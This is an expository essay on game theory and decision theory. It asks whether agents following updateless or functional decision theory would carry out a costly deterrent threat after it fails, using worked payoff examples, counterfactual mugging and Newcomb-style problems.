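# Would agents that choose whole policies carry out costly threats after deterrence has failed?

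## Costly threats and why they are hard to believe

A costly threat is a declared intention to harm another party if they do a certain thing, by an act that would also leave the threatener worse off than not doing it. Suppose Alice tells Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. The hunt would take time and money, she might get hurt, and she wouldn't get back what Bob took. If Bob believes her, he will presumably leave her things alone, and she never has to go after him. If he steals anyway, she must either carry out the threat at a loss or let it go. The standard answer in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is that she should let it go, and that Bob has no reason to believe her threat because he can see this in advance. According to a few more recent theories of rational choice, an agent should instead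 pick the best policy, meaning a complete rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and then follow it. On these theories, Alice may have reason to go after Bob even though it is too late to deter him.

"Threat" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling kept the word for announcements that one will do what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time comes. He suggested "warning" for cases where the speaker would have good reason to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since calling them suits her. If she says she will shoot him, and would much rather not, she is making a threat. The trespasser can believe the warning if he knows she is telling the truth about her interests, but the threat is harder to believe because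 her interests give her a reason not to carry it out.

Alice's threat is a deterrent, meant to stop Bob from harming her. She could also use a threat for extortion, which means extracting a concession that the target would not otherwise make. For example, she might tell Bob, who has no plans to take her property, that she will hunt him down and beat him unless he pays her. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that threats that demand something differ in practice from threats that forbid something. Alice can announce her deterrent threat and then do nothing for as long as Bob behaves, but a demand needs a deadline, or Bob can put off paying forever. Both threats are hard to believe for the same reason. If Bob refuses to pay, beating him will not produce the money, and Alice would again be hurting herself to no purpose.

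### The game between Alice and Bob

In a numerical example of the difficulty, Bob first chooses whether to steal. If he steals, Alice sees it and either lets it go or punishes him. The payoffs include everything each of them cares about, with zero as the position before anything happens.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob does not steal | 0 | 0 |
| Bob steals, Alice lets it go | −100 | +100 |
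| Bob steals, Alice punishes him | −400 | −400 |

Punishing Bob leaves Alice 300 worse off, on top of what she has already lost. It leaves Bob 500 worse off, turning his gain of 100 into a loss of 400.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first. Once Bob has stolen, Alice gets −100 if she lets it go and −400 if she carries out her threat, so she lets it go. Bob can predict this, so he expects +100 from stealing and 0 from not stealing, and he steals. The game ends at (−100, +100), with Alice's payoff written first, which is the same result as if she had made no threat.

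Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in getting out of it, because its deterrent value is gone and only the commitment remains as a motive for carrying it out. This is true of Bob and Alice, who each do better at (−100, +100) than at (−400, −400).

But Alice has more hope if we look at the game another way. Suppose both players choose complete plans before play begins. Bob decides whether to steal, and Alice decides what she will do if he does. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) recounts the argument by John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, that any game can be rewritten in this form. For Alice and Bob, the result is a table with four cells.

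| | Bob does not steal | Bob steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plans to let theft go | 0, 0 | −100, +100 |
| Alice plans to punish theft | 0, 0 | −400, −400 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Myerson's basic reason for caring about equilibria is that players could not all keep expecting any other pattern of play, because at least one of them would do better to depart from it.

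"Alice lets theft go, Bob steals" passes this test, and so does "Alice punishes, Bob does not steal". If Alice would punish, Bob gets −400 by stealing and 0 by not stealing, so he leaves her things alone. If Bob does not steal, Alice gets 0 whichever plan she holds, so she gains nothing by switching. Planning to punish does not lower her payoff, because she never has to act on the plan. This is true of threats in general, and Slantchev contrasts them with promises on this point. Someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it works, while someone who makes a threat has to do so only when it fails.

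Bob need not be certain that Alice would punish him. Let *p* be the probability that she would. Stealing then gives Bob, on average, 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, or 100 − 500*p*, which is no better than zero once *p* reaches one fifth. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, adds that deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of punishment after a provocation and the chance of punishment without one. If Bob thought that Alice might beat him up with probability *q* even when he had taken nothing, with the same loss of 500, he would hold back only if *p* − *q* were at least one fifth. Alice therefore could not deter him by beating people up at random, because *p* and *q* would then be equal.

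The threat also need not hurt Bob more than it hurts Alice. If punishing him cost Alice 3,000 and Bob only 150, Bob would be comparing 0 from not stealing with −50 from stealing, and he still would not steal if he believed her. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the common idea that a threat must do more damage to the target than to the threatener. Schelling does grant that the threatener's own cost matters if the target might blunder, because she must then allow for having to carry out the threat. Otherwise, Alice's cost affects only whether Bob should believe her.

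The game therefore has two opposite equilibria, and both satisfy the definition of Nash equilibrium. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between them. His requirement, subgame perfection, is that a strategy be optimal at every point in the game, including the points it is meant to prevent. The part of the game after the theft is itself a small game (a subgame) in which Alice makes the only move. Punishing gives her −400 and letting go gives her −100, so her plan to punish fails the requirement. This rules out the equilibrium in which Bob does not steal and leaves only the backward solution. The requirement applies even though play in the rejected equilibrium never reaches that subgame.

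Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, describe subgame perfection as ruling out "non-credible" threats. They also describe another refinement, trembling-hand perfection, under which each player's strategy must still be a best response when the other players make small mistakes. Alice's plan to punish fails this test too. Suppose that Bob, who intends not to steal, does so by accident one time in a thousand, whatever Alice plans. Planning to punish then leaves her 0.3 worse off on average than planning to let theft go, with no benefit in return. But this calculation holds Bob's conduct fixed while Alice's plan varies, and the threat was meant to make his conduct depend on her plan.

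### When carrying out the threat would be ordinary

People do carry out threats like Alice's, usually for reasons that the payoffs above leave out. A pure case has to exclude those reasons. Alice and Bob will never meet again. Nobody else will learn what she did, so she has no reputation to protect. She takes no pleasure in revenge, and she owns no device that would punish Bob automatically. If any of these conditions fails, the puzzle may disappear, because Alice is only 300 short of an ordinary reason to punish, and any one of the excluded reasons could make up the difference.

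Carrying out a costly threat can be worthwhile because of its effect on later encounters. If Bob would steal four more times after Alice let a theft go, but would stop after a beating, then by punishing him now she loses 300 to avoid losing 400. Schelling described threats to resist local aggression in a similar way. The country making the threat can be believed because carrying it out would make its future threats more credible, so it need not claim that this particular fight is worth having. A reputation with third parties works the same way. Schelling noted that a private motorist who threatens to sue over a minor accident is not very convincing, whereas an insurance company is, because it has other accidents to think about. Myerson goes further and says that reputation can be the primary force that keeps a state's strategic commitments credible.

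Repetition does not always make threats believable, though, as Selten (1974) found in *The Chain Store Paradox*. His example was a chain store that faces possible competitors in one market after another, but the same reasoning applies to Alice. Suppose twenty potential thieves will come to her one at a time, and everyone knows there will be twenty. After the last thief she has no reputation left to protect, so she lets him go. Punishing the nineteenth therefore cannot frighten the twentieth, so she lets the nineteenth go as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier thief, back to the first. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", since almost anybody in Alice's position would expect to do better by punishing the first few. Trockel (1986), who also examined the credibility of threats in this game, points to later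 models by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a little doubt about what the threatener wants is enough to make early punishment worthwhile. Reputation therefore gives Alice an ordinary reason to punish if the series has no known end, or if the thieves are not quite sure what she wants.

If beating Bob would give Alice satisfaction worth more than 300, she would prefer punishing him to letting it go, so her original statement was a warning, not a threat. People can also fake a desire for revenge, though Schelling suspected that those who really have one can do this most easily. In the pure case, Bob knows Alice's payoffs, and the −400 already includes any satisfaction she would get.

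The remaining option is a device that takes the decision out of the threatener's hands. Slantchev lists several, such as delegating the decision to somebody less tempted to back down, or destroying her own means of retreat. The most extreme is full automation. His example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off without any further human decision if there is an atomic explosion on Soviet territory. In the film, the Soviets have not told the Americans about it. Slantchev also warns that automation is dangerous if there is even a tiny chance of a false alarm, because a false alarm is then guaranteed to end in disaster.

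A milder device leaves Alice free to choose but changes her payoffs. She might deposit money with a third party and agree to forfeit it if she lets a theft go unpunished. Schelling analysed commitments as penalties of this kind, which work only when they are large enough to reverse the threatener's preference. Alice's penalty would have to exceed 300. If Bob could see the arrangement, he would not steal, and Alice would get 0 instead of −100, so setting it up would be worth up to 100 to her.

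In the pure case, Alice has no such arrangement. She can sincerely announce that she will punish theft, but after the theft she is still free to punish Bob or not. She may face this choice even if Bob would never steal from someone he expected to punish him, because he may have disbelieved her, misjudged her, or made a mistake.

### The reasoning behind the backward solution

Backward induction relies on a view about how one person should decide at one moment. Robert Rosenthal made this connection explicit in a paper submitted in 1980. He proposed treating finite games in which the players know the payoffs and see every move as one-player decision problems. At each move, a player assigns probabilities to all later choices and decides on that basis. After the theft, only Alice has choices left to make, so the game really has become a one-player problem.

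Under causal decision theory (CDT), the usual account of how to solve such a problem, an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best, given what she now knows. Alice knows that Bob has stolen, and nothing she does now can change that. A beating would cost her 300 and, in the pure case, bring her nothing in return, so under CDT she should stay at home.

Before the theft, CDT would recommend that Alice buy a commitment device at any price below 100, and it implies that she would be better off if Bob believed she punished thieves. But under CDT, this earlier advantage gives her no reason to punish him now. Alice would have kept her property if she were disposed to punish and Bob could recognise this. She loses it because she reasons as CDT recommends and Bob can follow her reasoning. Proponents of updateless decision theory, one of the theories that choose by policy, take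 this as a sign that her reasoning is wrong. Defenders of CDT reply that she is unlucky to face a Bob who rewards people for being disposed to act badly. The remaining question is whether there is a sound way of choosing that would lead Alice to punish.

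## How updateless and functional decision theory choose a policy

The two main proposals are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Both are easiest to follow through a thought experiment without a threat. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) imagines Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do in situations they never face. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

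Nesov ruled out the ordinary reasons for paying, much as the pure case does for Alice. You will never meet Omega again, and you didn't know about the game until the coin had landed, so you couldn't prepare for it. For readers who believe in many parallel worlds, he added that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so you can't console yourself with the thought that another version of you is collecting the $10,000.

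Before the toss, the two possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The average payoff from paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But you already know the coin landed tails. If you now give heads a probability of zero, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so you should refuse.

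The two calculations use the same payoffs and the same coin, and differ only in the probabilities. An updateful agent judges acts by the probabilities she holds after observing tails. An updateless agent judges policies by her prior, the probabilities she held before the observation, so she still counts the possibility that the coin landed heads. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a UDT agent pays, while agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) refuse, as do agents who follow evidential decision theory, which picks the act that would be the best news.

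Whether she pays depends on how accurate Omega is, though. Suppose Omega's prediction is right with probability *r*, whichever policy she holds. Paying is then worth 5,000*r* − 50 on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is better only if *r* is above 0.505, which is slightly better than chance.

The rest of the prior also affects which policy is best. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader proposed another being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly the people who would have refused Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*. Refusing is worth more once *p* is above about 0.33, so an updateless agent who started with such a prior would refuse Omega even after meeting it.

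### Updateless decision theory

Later in 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a general rule that leads an agent to pay. Dai framed the question from the position of an AI's decision algorithm, which has code *S* and receives an input *X* containing all its memories and everything it senses. The algorithm has to return an output, *Y*, and the question is what would follow if *S* returned *Y* on input *X* rather than something else.

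Any program that runs *S* on *X* will therefore get *Y* back, and so will any program that runs different code that must logically give the same answer. Omega's method of prediction could be such a program. Dai then treated the physical world as a very large program that runs *S* in one or more places. The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run.

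McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set the rule out exactly. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, gives each possible output an expected utility:

EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *E* is one way all the candidate worlds might run, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values that outcome, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the worlds would run that way if the agent returned *Y* on input *X*. The sum covers every *E*, and the agent returns the output with the highest total. Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and did not specify how it would work.

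The agent never sets a world's probability to zero because it conflicts with *X*. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, an agent who pays ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, or $5,050 on average. An agent who refuses has $100 either way, so paying gains $4,950 on average, the same as in Nesov's version. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains that the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and that learning you are in the tails world doesn't change the calculation.

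An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations, and the best policy usually does. Dai's example was an urn with five red balls and five white ones, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score under the prior is to answer 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answers.

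The agent's answer after a red ball doesn't affect her score in the worlds where a white ball came out first, so those worlds add the same amount to every option and she can ignore them. Her answer after tails does affect what she receives in the heads world, which is why the two problems come out differently. UDT therefore departs from ordinary updating only when what the agent does after an observation affects possibilities that the observation has ruled out. Alice's response to theft has this kind of effect if Bob bases his decision on a good guess about how she would respond.

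### Choosing outputs together

Dai later found a flaw in UDT 1.0. Suppose an experimenter copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating, and both win a prize if they choose differently.

Under UDT 1.0, the copy with number 1 works out what would happen if it chose A. That depends on what the same code returns for number 2, and the copy has no useful information about that, so A and B look equally good. If both copies break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and win nothing.

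Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to evaluate a complete rule *f* that assigns an output to every input. In McAllister's notation:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The agent finds the best *f* before looking at its input, then returns the output *f* assigns to that input. In the game with the copies, there are four such rules. "A for 1, B for 2" wins, and so does the reverse. Either will do, because both copies run the same calculation, break the tie in the same way and so choose the same rule. UDT 1.0 could also win if it were given a mathematical intuition that predicts the copy with number 2 will choose B, but that prediction doesn't follow from the formula.

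A threatener can face the same problem because she acts twice, first when she announces the threat and again after the target has ignored it. Suppose that threatening Bob lowers Alice's payoff by 1 because the conversation is awkward. Bob predicts her perfectly, but unless she threatens him, it doesn't occur to him that she might retaliate. The other payoffs are the same as in the original game, and Alice doesn't retaliate for any theft if she made no threat.

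| Alice's policy | Does Bob steal? | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Make the threat, and punish if he steals anyway | No | −1 |
| Make the threat, and let it go if he steals anyway | Yes | −101 |
| Make no threat, but punish if she had made one | Yes | −100 |
| Make no threat, and let it go even if she had made one | Yes | −100 |

With UDT 1.1, Alice compares the four policies and picks the one that gives her −1. With UDT 1.0, she can get stuck with a policy that gives her −100. Suppose she is certain that she would make no threat. Then her output for the input "I threatened him and he stole anyway" has no effect, so letting go is as good as punishing. If she expects to let go, making the threat would only lose her 1 more. She therefore sees no reason to change either output while the other stays the same.

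Alice falls into this trap only if she is certain that she won't make the threat. If she gives making it even a small probability *s*, the expected payoff from punishing is 100*s* higher than from not punishing, and once she expects to punish, the threat is worth making. The trap applies over a much wider range of *s* if she has a poor memory, so that her input after the theft is only "Bob has stolen" and she must respond the same way whether or not she threatened him. Punishing would then lose her 300 with no benefit in the worlds where she made no threat, so it is better than not punishing only if *s* is above three quarters. UDT 1.1 avoids the trap in both versions because Alice chooses her threat and her response together.

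### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) reaches a similar rule by changing CDT. Under CDT, an agent supposes that her physical act is different and works out what that would cause. Under FDT, she treats her act as the output of a mathematical function of her beliefs, goals and observations, and supposes that the function has a different output. In that supposed case, anything else that depends on the function's output changes too.

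Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation between two physical systems whose behaviour depends on the same function because both compute it. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too. It would make no sense to imagine one working calculator giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is related to that agent as one calculator is to the other.

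Correlation alone does not make one thing subjunctively dependent on another. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one had been green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

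The rules for CDT and FDT look much alike when written side by side. Let *V* be the value of the outcome and *x* the agent's observation. A CDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*]

and an FDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on that variable, and leaves everything else unchanged. *P* stands for the agent's probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents what her procedure returns when she observes *x*. She can try out different values for it without knowing which one she will settle on.

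The CDT formula conditions on the observation *x*, so the agent considers only worlds in which she observes *x*. The FDT formula uses *x* to specify the variable she sets, which is her procedure's output for *x*. When an FDT agent sees something new, she keeps her probabilities unchanged and supposes different values for her procedure's output for the new observation. In counterfactual mugging, the variable is her procedure's output on tails. She still gives the coin even odds, but Omega's prediction changes with the variable, so she pays.

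Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent can see inside both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to take both or only box B.

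A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An FDT agent considers what her decision procedure returns when box B is full. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty.

Suppose the procedure returns "take only box B". With probability 0.99 the predictor has foreseen this, the box is full, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong, the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes. Her average payoff in dollars is 990,000 + 10*q*.

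Suppose instead that it returns "take both". With probability 0.99 the predictor has foreseen this and left the box empty, and she gets $1,000 if she then takes both. With probability 0.01 the box is full by mistake and she gets $1,001,000. The average is 10,010 + 990*q*. (The paper has the garbled figure "$110,00" where 10,010 should be.)

She gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when box B is empty, so *q* should be 1. The averages are then $990,010 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both. The ranking would be the same for any other value of *q*. So she takes only box B, although she can see the other $1,000 and could take it too. She reasons that if she took both, she would probably have been looking at an empty box.

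An agent who takes only the full box ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had taken both, just as someone who pays Omega ends up $100 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes hardly ever see a full one. They also argue that the problem has the same structure as Derek Parfit's more familiar one, in which a driver will rescue a person dying in the desert only if she can tell that the person will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Many people think the rescued person should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt intuitions that favour paying the driver but taking both boxes.

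In the rule as printed, the agent chooses an act for the observation she has made, as in UDT 1.0. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which she chooses a policy and then applies it, as in UDT 1.1. They omit that version to keep the explanation simple, and they expect the difference to matter only in some problems with several agents. Because threats involve at least two agents, the policy version is safer to assume here.

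Yudkowsky had earlier proposed timeless decision theory, which also treats a choice as the output of a computation, but it did not lead agents to pay in counterfactual mugging. The LessWrong Wiki describes its answer as apparently undefined for a single encounter, and reports that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the game were repeated, because this would improve one's chance of the $10,000 in the next round. A CDT agent could pay for the same reason. So an agent may recognise that predictions depend on her procedure and still refuse Omega, if she has discarded the heads world before calculating.

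Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based causal decision theory. It keeps CDT's view that only causal dependence matters, rather than logical dependence, but the agent evaluates policies and, for certain observations, refuses to condition on what she has seen. Barnett presents this refusal as counterintuitive but useful to an agent who needs other people to rely on her assurances.

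### Commitment, policy and prediction

Alice's case depends on distinguishing three easily confused things: having made a commitment, acting as one would have wished to commit, and having others predict that one will act that way.

A commitment is an earlier act that now limits an agent's options or changes their payoffs. Nesov gives the example of a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse to give Omega its $100. A CDT agent bound by this contract pays Omega, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Alice's deposit, which she forfeits if she lets a theft go, works in the same way. UDT and FDT aren't needed to justify paying or punishing in such cases, because the commitment has already made it the best act by CDT's standards.

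An agent can act as it would have wished to commit without having made an earlier commitment. The person Omega approaches has committed to nothing and has never thought about the game. If she pays, it is because she works out then which policy was best under her prior. A reply in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes this as computing "your decisions on the spot". Yudkowsky and Soares see a practical advantage in this, since real commitments take foresight and often money. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it should be rational to "predictably behave as though one has precommitted". Defenders of CDT reject this step.

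Asking what a CDT agent would have wished is also not enough, because her answer depends on when she hears about Omega's game. If she heard about it before Omega made its prediction, she would bind herself to pay, because doing so would cause a better prediction. If she heard about it after the prediction but before the coin landed, she would refuse, because the prediction would be settled and binding herself could only lose her money. A UDT agent gives the same answer at both times, because she treats the prediction as depending on her output regardless of when Omega made it.

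A policy of punishing theft benefits Alice only if Bob's expectations depend on her actual policy. Bob might wrongly expect Alice to punish him, in which case she would keep her property at no cost. He might also steal because he doesn't realise that she would punish him. Suppose that he would steal with the same probability *t* whatever her policy. Punishing would then give her −400*t* on average and letting the theft go −100*t*, so she would let it go under UDT, just as she would under CDT.

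### Supposing that one's procedure had a different output

Neither theory has an agreed account of how to suppose that one's own procedure had returned a different output. If a procedure returns "refuse" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To work out what would have happened if it had returned "pay", the agent must reason about a logical impossibility. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Ordinary logic can't separate the sensible ones from the absurd ones, because anything follows from a contradiction, so "if I paid, Omega would give me a million dollars" would be as true as any sensible alternative.

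In UDT the gap is in the function *M*, since Dai assumes that the agent has a mathematical intuition that supplies the right probabilities. FDT has the gap in its graph *G*, because the theory lacks a method for working out subjunctive dependence like the one Pearl gave for working out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has developed such a method and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses one approach that uses graphs and another that uses proof search.

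Yudkowsky and Soares found that having the agent imagine she used a different procedure only moves the problem, even though there is nothing impossible about that supposition. The predictor in the story has studied her actual procedure, so for the imagined change to affect the prediction, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual procedure would predict as if it behaved like the new one. That is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

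Some proponents of functional decision theory regard the difficulty of reasoning about choices an agent won't make as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison seems only partly reassuring, because the mathematicians usually don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent with a simple enough problem can work out what she will do and must still make sense of the alternatives.

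The thought experiments fill the gap by stipulation. In Nesov's, Omega predicts correctly, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's, the predictor is right 99% of the time because she has a good model of the agent. Nobody has stipulated how Bob forms his opinion of Alice. If he has known her for years and follows her reasoning closely, then supposing that she would let a theft go means supposing that he expected her to. If he has only noticed that she is tall and looks bad-tempered, his opinion would have been the same whatever her procedure returned, much like the colour of the calculator in Tokyo.

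## The argument that a policy-choosing agent carries out a failed threat

Suppose Bob does know Alice well, so that his guess about how she would respond to a theft depends on how she really would respond. The argument that she should punish him even after her threat has failed then has four premises:

1. Whether Bob steals depends on what Alice would do if he stole.
2. Alice should rank policies by their average payoff under her prior, which still includes the possibility that Bob doesn't steal.
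3. Under that prior, punishing theft has a higher average payoff than letting it go.
4. Alice should do what the highest-ranked policy prescribes, even if another act would be better for her in the situation she has reached.

It follows that if Bob steals, Alice should punish him. The claims about how Bob behaves and what Alice loses (1 and 3) may be true of some thieves but not others. Defenders of CDT reject the claims about how to choose (2 and 4), whatever the thief is like.

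Each part of the argument has a counterpart in counterfactual mugging:

| Counterfactual mugging | Alice's threat |
|---|---|
| The coin lands tails | Bob steals |
| You pay Omega $100 | Alice punishes Bob, at a cost of 300 |
| You would have won $10,000 on heads | Alice keeps the 100 that a thief she deters would have taken |
| Omega predicts whether you would pay | Bob predicts whether Alice would punish |

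The resemblance is closest if Alice treats Bob's character as a coin that landed before she met him. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he is deterrable, meaning he would steal only if she would let the theft go. She gives a 10% chance that he is determined and would steal whatever her policy, and a 10% chance that he is honest and wouldn't steal. Compared with letting theft go, a policy of punishing it saves her 100 if Bob is deterrable, loses her 300 if he is determined, and makes no difference if he is honest. On average, she gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 50.

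Alice never punishes anyone she deterred, just as the person who hands Omega $100 is never the one who receives $10,000.

### What Bob's choice has to depend on

A correlation between punishing thieves and keeping one's property isn't enough for premise 1. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. Smokers therefore die of cancer more often than other people, but an FDT agent who enjoys smoking still smokes, because the lesion would have the same effect whatever her decision procedure returned.

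A threat has the same flaw if Bob judges Alice only by her looks. One test is whether a CDT agent would want to secretly bind herself to punish before Bob judges her. She would gain from this if Bob works out what she would do, but not if he judges her by her looks.

The dependence can be hard to establish even in everyday cases. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined that while you are out, a neighbour buys you a $100 lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $10,000, and asks for his money back when it loses. Another reader pointed out that this matches Omega's game only if the neighbour would have withheld the prize from someone he didn't expect to repay him.

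There is some evidence that threats do affect what people do. *Credible Threats* (2025), an economics paper, reports that they successfully deter people from exploiting a strategic advantage over the person making the threat. But a threat can deter someone who has no idea whether the threatener means it, and premise 1 requires more than that. Bob needs some information beyond her words, such as years of acquaintance or a record of what she did to earlier thieves. (The pure case rules out effects on later encounters, but it doesn't stop Bob from knowing about earlier ones.)

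Alice is better off if Bob is good at predicting what she will do. If he can't predict her at all, he may steal from her however firmly she has resolved to punish him. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats are feasible, mentions an argument that the party who is worse at predicting can have the advantage, because the other party can verify its commitments.

### When punishing is the better policy

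Let *L* be what the theft costs Alice and *c* the further cost of punishing it. Let π be the probability that Bob steals if she would let it go, and ε the probability that he steals if she would punish him. Her average payoff is −π*L* if she lets theft go and −ε(*L* + *c*) if she punishes it, so punishing is the better policy if and only if

ε(*L* + *c*) < π*L*

In the running example, *L* is 100 and *c* is 300. If π is 0.9, the two policies compare like this:

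| Chance that Bob steals from a punisher (ε) | Punish theft | Let theft go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 | −90 |
| 0.225 | −90 | −90 |
| 0.3 | −120 | −90 |

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a related derivation in an earlier dispute about nuclear deterrence.

The inequality can also be written (π − ε)*L* > ε*c*, where the left side is the average loss Alice avoids by deterring thefts and the right side is the average cost of punishing the thefts she fails to deter. Proponents of UDT usually say informally that the policy is worth having because Alice rarely has to act on it. By the inequality, "rarely" means that her policy cuts the chance of theft to less than *L*/(*L* + *c*) of what it would otherwise be, whatever π is. With these payoffs, that fraction is a quarter.

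An updateful agent who has seen the theft in effect sets both π and ε to 1, since Bob has already stolen whatever she does now. The inequality then becomes *L* + *c* < *L*, which is false for any positive cost. An updateless agent still uses 0.9 and 0.1, though the two agents may agree completely about what Bob has done, what he is like and what a beating would cost.

Punishing is the better policy only if predictions are much more accurate than they have to be in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Bob steals whenever he expects Alice to let it go, never steals when he expects her to punish him, and is right with probability *r* whatever her policy. Then π is *r* and ε is 1 − *r*, and punishing is better only if *r* is above 0.8. Omega had to be right only slightly more than half the time, because the agent stood to gain a hundred times what it would lose by paying. Alice stands to gain only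 a third of what she would lose by punishing, so Bob has to be more than a moderately good judge of character.

The result also depends on how far back her prior goes. These calculations start just before Bob decides, when Alice already knows that she has something to steal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an updateless agent who reasons from an "original position", in which she was as likely to receive a threat as to make one. The analysis suggests that if other people's decisions are closely enough correlated with hers, she may conclude that she should never extort anyone, even when she would profit from it.

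The same reasoning can count against punishing theft. Suppose Alice was equally likely to end up as the owner or the thief, and both would follow the policy she chooses. If owners let theft go, the owner loses 90 on average and the thief gains 90, so she expects 0. If owners punish theft, with ε at 0.1, the owner and the thief each lose 40 on average, so she expects −40. She would rather let theft go, because in this example theft only moves 100 from one person to the other, whereas punishment hurts both. If victims lost more than 200 per theft, with the other numbers the same, she would prefer to punish it. An agent that uses the prior it had when its builders wrote its code might therefore choose differently from one that uses the prior it had only a few minutes ago.

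### Punishing some of the time

Besides the two policies considered so far, Alice could punish a theft with some probability *p*. As in the original game, a deterrable Bob doesn't steal once *p* is above 0.2. Alice's average payoff is then −ε(*L* + *pc*). If *p* is just above 0.2 and ε stays at 0.1, this is −0.1 × (100 + 60), or about −16, compared with −40 if she punishes every theft.

Punishing only some thefts can also be better than letting every theft go, even when punishing all of them is worse. At ε = 0.3, punishing every theft is worth −120, which is worse than letting every theft go. Punishing just over a fifth of thefts is worth about −48, which is better than either. With these payoffs, partial punishment is better than letting every theft go as long as ε is below about 0.56.

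But punishing too rarely is worse than never punishing. If Alice punishes one theft in ten, Bob still expects to gain from stealing, so he steals with probability 0.9 and her average payoff is −0.9 × (100 + 30), or −117. Since she may misjudge how much Bob minds a beating, it makes sense for her to punish more often than the minimum needed to deter him. Punishing 40% of thefts would give her an average payoff of −22, only 6 lower than at the minimum.

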